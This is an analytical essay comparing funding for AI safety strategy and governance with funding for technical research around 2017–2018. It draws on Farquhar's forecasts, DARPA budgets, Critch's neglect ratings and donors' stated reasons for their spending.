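Farquhar forecast that the safety community would spend $2.14m on strategy in 2017. The four commitments come to roughly 4 to 5 times that. For 2018, the budgets and staff lists of strategy and governance organisations suggest spending of $0.9m to $1.4m, and the four commitments come to 7 to 15 times that. The 2018 multiple is higher partly because the Partnership grew and partly because the 2018 estimate of strategy spending leaves out much of what Farquhar counted.

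The 2017 total is probably too high, because new institutions take time to hire people and spend money. The Leverhulme Centre expected its research posts to begin in April 2017. If it spent at its full rate from then on, it spent about $1.0m that year. If the fund's first recipients spent their $7.6m evenly over 12 months from July, they spent about $3.6m of it in 2017. If Carnegie Mellon had not yet spent anything, the four together spent about $5.4m, or two and a half times Farquhar's strategy forecast. If the fund's recipients spread their spending over two years instead of one, the total falls to $3.6m, which is still 1.7 times his forecast.

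Some of this money also overlaps with the money already counted. Farquhar's 2017 forecast includes, under AI ethics, $0.5m for one programme at the Leverhulme Centre and $0.5m for Carnegie Mellon, so adding all four commitments to his field total would count $1m twice. FHI is another likely overlap. The Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) describes FHI as a partner in the Leverhulme Centre, so Farquhar's figure for FHI's macrostrategy may include some of the same money.

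The gap in staff may have been smaller than the gap in funding, at least at the two universities whose plans are known. The Leverhulme Centre planned about ten postdoctoral posts, and Carnegie Mellon planned two professorships and three doctoral fellowships. These roughly 15 positions are comparable to the 12 to 23 non-technical people in the safety community at the end of 2016, but they exclude anyone paid by the fund or the Partnership.

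### Was it governance in the relevant sense?

The Partnership is the strongest reason to count this money. Its founders were rivals, and Parloff noted that they were increasingly using AI to compete in consumer electronics and business software. Having a place where they already meet would help such companies agree on precautions that none of them wants to adopt alone. The Partnership's rules also required equal numbers of board members from non-profits and companies. Its directors in 2017 included Dario Amodei, lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and Francesca Rossi, who had received FLI funding for a project at Padova.

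Some of the fund's awards could help with coordination too. MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects* describes an award to the Leverhulme Centre for lawyers and technical researchers to work together on interpretability, making an AI system's decisions understandable to people. Inspectors checking whether a laboratory had kept to a safety agreement might need the same methods. Another award went to ITS Rio, a Brazilian institute that planned to host a symposium with the Berkman Klein Center for almost 80 research centres around the world. Some of these projects could meet Muehlhauser's standard, which doesn't depend on motive.

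However, most of the work was about other problems. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, the joint Harvard and MIT project behind the fund, lists its aims as fairness, human autonomy and justice, and calls the areas it supports "near-term". Among the first recipients, AI Now would study bias and healthcare, Access Now would help apply Europe's new data protection law, and Data & Society would examine the hidden human labour in supposedly intelligent systems. The descriptions of the seven smaller awards do not mention catastrophic risk or a race between companies or states. The Partnership said at its launch that it did not intend to lobby governments, which limited what it could do about competition between states.

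Even on the same subject, the questions differed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used Uber's fatal crash to show how competition can push engineers to drop a precaution. Self-driving vehicles were also one of the fund's three main areas, but the initiative asked which moral intuitions people have about these vehicles and how designers could build those intuitions in. The Media Lab had already collected 2.5 million responses, according to the Knight Foundation, on whether a car should save its passengers or certain pedestrians, but those responses would not have shown why Uber's engineers switched off the emergency brake.

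If between 18% and 27% of the 2017 total supported work on the problems that strategy researchers cared about, that money would double Farquhar's strategy forecast. Without FHI's macrostrategy, his forecast is only $0.84m, and 7% to 11% of the total would be enough to double it. For the Leverhulme Centre, the middle row of the next table uses one employee's estimate that perhaps a quarter of the staff did relevant work. Nobody has published a similar estimate for the fund or the Partnership, so the row uses an assumed share of a tenth for each.

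| What counts as policy work in 2017 | Policy | Technical | Policy's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safety community's strategy only | $2.1m | $5.7m | 27% |
| Plus a quarter of Leverhulme, a tenth of the fund and a tenth of the Partnership | $3.1m–$3.5m | $5.7m | 35–38% |
| Plus all four commitments | $10.0m–$13.7m | $5.7m | 64–71% |

The technical column is Farquhar's forecast for companies, universities and MIRI. Leaving his separate ethics category out of the table avoids the overlap with Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon. The middle row is the most sensible of the three for a question about catastrophic risk, although its percentages depend on the assumed tenths.

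### Technical work outside the community

The comparison in the last row is unfair to technical research because it includes outside work only for policy. It counts a study of bias in criminal justice as policy work but leaves out engineers who were making self-driving cars safer. Farquhar left them out too, because he found it much harder to judge which outside technical research was relevant and to get budgets for it.

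The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid for a good deal of this work. In August 2017, DARPA (2017) announced Assured Autonomy, a programme to guarantee the safety of systems that keep learning, such as driverless vehicles and drones. One contract under the programme went to HRL Laboratories, a Californian research company, in May 2018. Thirty-four groups had bid for the work. HigherGov, a directory of government contracts, lists the contract at up to $12.6m over six years and four months, which averages $2.0m a year, about what MIRI spent in 2017.

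DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes another programme, which was meant to help soldiers understand AI systems and know when to trust them. Similar work at a safety organisation would probably count as technical alignment, since people cannot easily correct a system they do not understand.

DARPA's budget categories are too broad to show how much it spent on such work. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists $262.4m for cyber security and $69.2m for "artificial intelligence and human-machine symbiosis" in the 2018 fiscal year. The cyber security money included $35.4m for restarting the power grid after an attack and $17.0m for protecting private data. Neither project aimed to make an AI system do what its users want. A third project in the same budget line, listed at $15.2m, was developing "safe and reliable" programs that would break into hijacked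 computers and disable the malicious software there. That project could count as AI safety, ordinary security or a new military capability.

The result depends heavily on what share of this money counts as safety funding. The two headings total $331.6m, and 1.7% of that would equal Farquhar's whole technical forecast for 2017. The following table adds a share of this money to his forecast and keeps all four policy commitments.

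| Share of the two DARPA headings that counts | Technical total | Policy's share |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | $5.7m | 64–71% |
| 1% | $9.0m | 53–60% |
| 10% | $38.8m | 21–26% |

These shares are only illustrative, and they combine a calendar year with a fiscal year that began in October 2017. But counting a tenth of the money under two budget headings at one agency brings policy's share back to slightly below the 27% it had within the safety community.

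The same budget also contains money for multi-agent research that isn't labelled as such, including $18.0m for a contest between radios that learn to share the airwaves without knowing in advance how the others work.

A complete total for technical work would have to include other government agencies, universities and companies in many countries. Companies rarely publish what they spend on reliability, and much of that work is part of building the product. An engineer who stops a car's vision system from mistaking a lorry for the sky makes the car both safer and easier to sell, and her employer has no reason to record which of her hours were for safety. The policy total is also incomplete, because it covers only four commitments and leaves out government officials, law schools and most independent research groups. The share of all AI safety and policy money that went to policy before 2019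 will remain unknown until someone surveys technical and policy work using the same rule for what counts.

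## Do the figures show neglect?

Even a complete survey of safety and policy funding would not settle whether this work was neglected, because people use the word in three ways. They may mean that a subject received a small share of the money, a small sum, or less than the problem deserved.

### Share, sum and need

Budgets can test a claim about governance's share of funding, but the result depends on which total is used. According to *How sure are we about this AI stuff* (2018), only about 5% of Open Philanthropy's grants went to reducing risks from AI. Muehlhauser's estimates put governance at 22% to 64% of the money in Open Philanthropy's fourteen early AI grants. If the 5% refers to money, governance received roughly 1% to 3% of everything Open Philanthropy gave.

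Strategy and governance groups spent roughly $0.9m to $1.4m in 2018, and the best estimate for multi-agent safety work is $0.6m to $0.7m. DARPA budgeted $18.0m that fiscal year for a single contest between radios. Both sums are small by comparison, but so is the $3.5m that MIRI expected to spend on technical research. The small sum for multi-agent work therefore doesn't show that donors treated it worse than the rest of the field.

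Most critics of the safety community claim that a subject received less than it deserved. To show this, they need both spending figures and an estimate of how much work the subject needed. Budgets and staff lists don't contain that estimate. Ten researchers might be plenty for one question in game theory and far too few for preventing conflict among millions of AI systems.

### Critch's ratings

Andrew Critch has made the most detailed case that research on settings with many people and many AIs fell short of what was needed. In November 2020, he published *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, which scores ten research areas from 0 to 10 on how much further work would help humanity survive, how much a safety researcher would learn from it, and how neglected the area was in 2015 and 2020, with a forecast for 2030. By "neglect" he meant how much technical progress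 an area had made relative to how much he thought it needed.

| Research area | Simplest case it applies to | Helpfulness | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | One AI | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Agent foundations | One AI | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Several AIs | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Preference learning | One person, one AI | 1 | 5 | 1 |
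| Side-effect minimisation | One person, one AI | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Human-robot interaction | One person, one AI | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | One person, one AI | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Fairness | Several people, one AI | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Computational social choice | Several people, one AI | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Accountability | Several people, several AIs | 8 | 8 | 7 |

In Critch's scheme, only multi-agent reinforcement learning and accountability involve several AI systems. Computational social choice, the study of algorithms for making group decisions, is also relevant because he includes mechanism design, the subject of Harvard's FLI project, in it.

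His neglect scores for 2015 differ little between the six areas with one AI and at most one person, which average 6.3, and the other four, which average 6.8. Agent foundations could reasonably move to the second group, since much of it is about how agents deal with each other, and the averages would then be 5.8 and 7.2. On his original grouping, the helpfulness scores differ more, averaging 3.8 and 5.8. His case therefore depends more on how valuable he thought the research was than on how little of it existed.

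Critch considered multi-agent reinforcement learning only somewhat neglected in 2015, and expected its neglect score to fall to zero by 2030. He thought the most promising projects were those that get independently trained programs to cooperate on competitive tasks, because they might prevent fleets of machines from fighting and hurting bystanders. But even these projects worried him, because machines that cooperate well with each other could gradually shut people out.

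He gave accountability a high score because there was little technical work on it. Technology companies could experiment privately with dangerous AI without the certification, standard safety procedures and outside audits required of drug companies that made synthetic viruses. In scoring computational social choice, he imagined a world where companies had sold obedient AI systems to almost everyone. Events would then move too fast for people to monitor, so society would need algorithms to keep other algorithms in check.

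Critch also wanted technical research done early because governments rarely demand something that looks impossible. If a method for making AI systems accountable is ten years away, companies can plausibly claim that nobody could comply with a law requiring it. They would find this much harder to claim if researchers had already published a partial solution. On this view, a shortage of technical work in 2015 could weaken governance years later, even if there were many policy researchers by then.

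All these scores are judgements, and Critch said he gave essentially no weight to other researchers' opinions. Some scores also combine a field's size with its need for more researchers. He gave human-robot interaction a 5 for neglect in 2015 because he wanted most AI researchers to move into it, but said he would have given it a 4 based on its size alone.

The ratings are also hard to compare with the safety community's budgets because they cover research by anyone, including the many computer scientists who worked on multi-agent learning for reasons other than safety. They leave out policy research, so they can't show whether governance was neglected.

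### How far the reply reaches

Defenders can point out that strategy took about 23% of the safety community's spending in 2016, or 15% to 20% after a correction for FHI's other work. That is a substantial share for a field with so few people. FHI had also released a mathematical model of a race between AI developers in 2013, when hardly anyone else worked on AI safety. In August 2018 its governance programme released Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda that had taken more than a year to draft.

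This is a fair answer to the complaint that nobody studied competition between developers, although strategy's share falls to 9% or less on the narrowest definition. It is a much weaker answer for multi-agent technical work. *Racing to the Precipice* models how careful rival teams of people will be, but an engineer could not use it to build a program that bargains safely. The middle estimate of multi-agent spending in 2018 also includes the cost of an FHI researcher and part of The Anh Han's project, both on races. Without them, the estimate falls to between $0.5m and $0.6m, of which $0.15m is an assumed salary at MIRI.

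The defenders' best technical example is the research connected with MIRI on programs that read each other's code and cooperate. But this work belongs to agent foundations, which Critch rated the most neglected of his ten areas. He estimated that about half of the world's progress in the area came from MIRI, which had only a small staff working on it. So good papers on cooperation existed, but very few people were writing them.

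It is less clear that this gap mattered. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who co-wrote the FairBot paper, questioned Critch's priorities in the comments on Critch's post. He argued that if researchers learn to make each AI system do what its user wants, companies and governments could use such systems much as they use employees, and systems acting for different people could deal with each other through markets and democracies. Christiano agreed that these institutions would need to improve and thought this work was among the most important anyone could do, but he didn't think computer scientists were the best people to do it.

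Critch replied that giving everyone a powerful and obedient assistant would not automatically make society healthier, and might hasten its destruction. People who can't tell what someone else's AI is doing, or whether it is fair, may fight over it. He therefore wanted engineers to design AI systems from the start to be transparent, and to be fair and beneficial in ways other people could check.

If Christiano is right, funding governance was the proper response to a world of many AIs, and the defenders' reply answers most of the charge of neglect. On Critch's view, that funding could not replace the missing technical work. The two disagree about what will be dangerous in the future, so we can't tell from past budgets which of them is right.

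### One share, four possible histories

Suppose a donor gives $900,000 to single-agent alignment and $100,000 to research on conflict between AI systems. The 10% share for conflict research may not reflect the donor's priorities, because different histories could produce the same figure. Each row of the table describes one.

| Explanation | Proposals on AI conflict | What the donor does |
|---|---|---|
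| The donor imagines a single powerful AI | Ten good ones | Funds one and thinks the rest irrelevant |
| Newcomers have no training route | One good one and twenty from untrained graduates | Funds the good one |
| The work might do harm | Ten good ones | Funds one and fears that the rest could backfire |
| Hardly anyone works on the subject | One good one | Funds it and would gladly fund more |

A list of rejected proposals would show whether the donor turned down good work or had little to choose from. This matters because persuading the donor to take conflict more seriously would do little for a subject with one qualified applicant. A reader would also need the donor's notes to find out whether good proposals seemed irrelevant or dangerous to the donor.

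### Did donors imagine a single AI?

Critics who blame the lone-AI picture for any neglect need evidence that it influenced decisions. Reviewers' comments dismissing multi-agent proposals would be the best evidence, but the rejected FLI applications are not public. FLI's 2015 call for proposals had no heading for interaction between AIs, which offers some support.

Donors' stated aims count against this explanation in the case of governance. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Open Philanthropy asked for strategic and policy work as well as technical research. In a 2017 talk, Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme, distinguished "misalignment risks", where AI systems do not reliably do what people want, from "strategic risks", which depend on how influential people and institutions react to advanced AI. Open Philanthropy also paid Robin Hanson to study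 a world with many powerful actors.

The explanation is more plausible for technical research. Dewey's strategic risks were about how people would react, so a funder could take them seriously and still assume that technical researchers should work on one system at a time. None of Open Philanthropy's fourteen awards had multi-agent safety as its stated purpose.

Commercial incentives could have produced the same pattern. Critch argued that companies have strong reasons to make their own products reliable, because unreliable products are hard to sell. In a podcast interview for the Future of Life Institute, he said the most likely source of existential risk was harm to outsiders from competition between many AIs and their owners. He thought industry had no natural incentive to prevent such harm. Company teams accounted for a third of the growth in the safety community's spending between 2014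 and 2016, so some of the tilt towards single-agent work may have come from companies studying their own products.

### Missing training routes

In his post for AI Impacts, Farquhar thought it likely that non-technical funding had lagged because the "pipeline" for such work was harder to specify and improve, but he gave no figures for applicants or training places. He suggested creating a master's or doctoral course in AI strategy.

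In an interview published as *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Dafoe said his group was struggling to build a career pipeline, although many talented people wanted to help. AI strategy had no main conference, and no paper that introduced newcomers to it as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did for technical research. Dafoe's own agenda, which he hoped would help, came out about two years after that paper.

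A two-year gap also fits Dafoe's account of the field's history. Several people at a conference had told him that strategy was two years behind technical safety. He thought AI researchers had noticed the dangers first because social scientists and politicians were further from the technology. If so, the low share partly reflects a late start. But FLI gave $1.5m to a strategy centre in 2015, in the same round as its first technical grants, so at least one large donor was ready to fund strategy before most researchers were ready to work on it.

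The available grant records only partly support the pipeline explanation. Open Philanthropy's fourteen listed awards include $1.55m for training people in technical fields (the AI Fellowship, the programmers' retraining and the two scholarships), but no comparable award for students of governance. But the list omits half of Open Philanthropy's early governance awards, and FHI's large 2018 award included money for a general training programme. Job adverts and applicant numbers would test the explanation properly.

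The advice charity 80,000 Hours launched a detailed guide to careers in AI policy and strategy in June 2017. Wiblin (2017) mentioned the guide when introducing the interview *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*. The title suggests that people in the field saw a shortage of researchers, but it doesn't show how many posts were open or how long they stayed unfilled.

### Policies that might backfire

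Muehlhauser gave a different reason for caution. Open Philanthropy often could not tell whether achieving a policy goal would make the world safer or more dangerous, a problem he called "sign uncertainty". For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might increase that risk by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards.

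He used a calculation to show how a donor might compare grants. If a $1m grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of achieving nothing, its expected benefit is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit per $25,000. If it instead has a 30% chance of achieving nothing and a 30% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 40 − 30 = 10 units, and each unit costs $100,000. The grant is still worth something, but a donor with better options would probably turn it down.

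Notes from before 2019 in which a donor rejected a policy proposal for this reason would be strong evidence. No such notes have come to light, and Muehlhauser wrote his article after the 2020 US election. *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, an undated piece of careers advice, is similarly cautious. It suggests that newcomers spend their first few years learning about the issues and meeting people rather than pushing for a particular proposal.

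This uncertainty could explain why donors spent little on campaigning for particular laws. It is a poor explanation for low spending on research, because research is how donors would find out which policies help. Muehlhauser's own list of priorities includes research into which goals are worth pursuing, along with training and advice for governments. Open Philanthropy also awarded $55m to CSET in January 2019 despite the uncertainty.

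Technical research can backfire too. Critch feared that multi-agent research would help machines collude, but he also thought that most alignment research would bring powerful AI into use sooner and leave less time for treaties. A donor who shared both worries would have had reason to hesitate before funding either kind of research.

### Too few people to fund

Unspent money and unfilled posts are the best evidence of a shortage of people, and the Effective Altruism Foundation reported both. In late 2018 it had $1.4m in reserves, enough for 18 months, and suggested that donors who were undecided between causes give elsewhere that year. It had filled one of the two posts it had advertised. It also said it was unsure how many opportunities it would find to support the research it wanted outside its own organisation. Its fund spent slowly in 2019, which is consistent with that doubt.

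The evidence is weaker for governance. Muehlhauser wrote that relatively few people working on AI governance shared Open Philanthropy's focus on AI that could transform the world. In 2016, Open Philanthropy was unsure whether it would find very large funding opportunities that year, but this applied to AI risk as a whole. Technical groups such as MIRI also had trouble hiring. A shortage of people can keep a whole field small, but it lowers governance's share only if governance has more trouble finding people than technical research does.

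Dafoe thought governance had enough candidates and answerable questions. He said people from less suitable backgrounds could retrain within a year and produce useful work. His group had made little progress on many of its ideas because its members spent so much time giving talks and building a community. More money might have helped with this, for example by paying other people to organise events, but it could not quickly produce experienced supervisors.

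Funders can also cause the shortage they complain about. The Effective Altruism Foundation admitted that its earlier fundraising approach was a poor way to fund individual scholars and little-known groups, which it now most wanted to support. It also regretted not doing more to publish a research agenda, which would probably have helped it coordinate with outside researchers.
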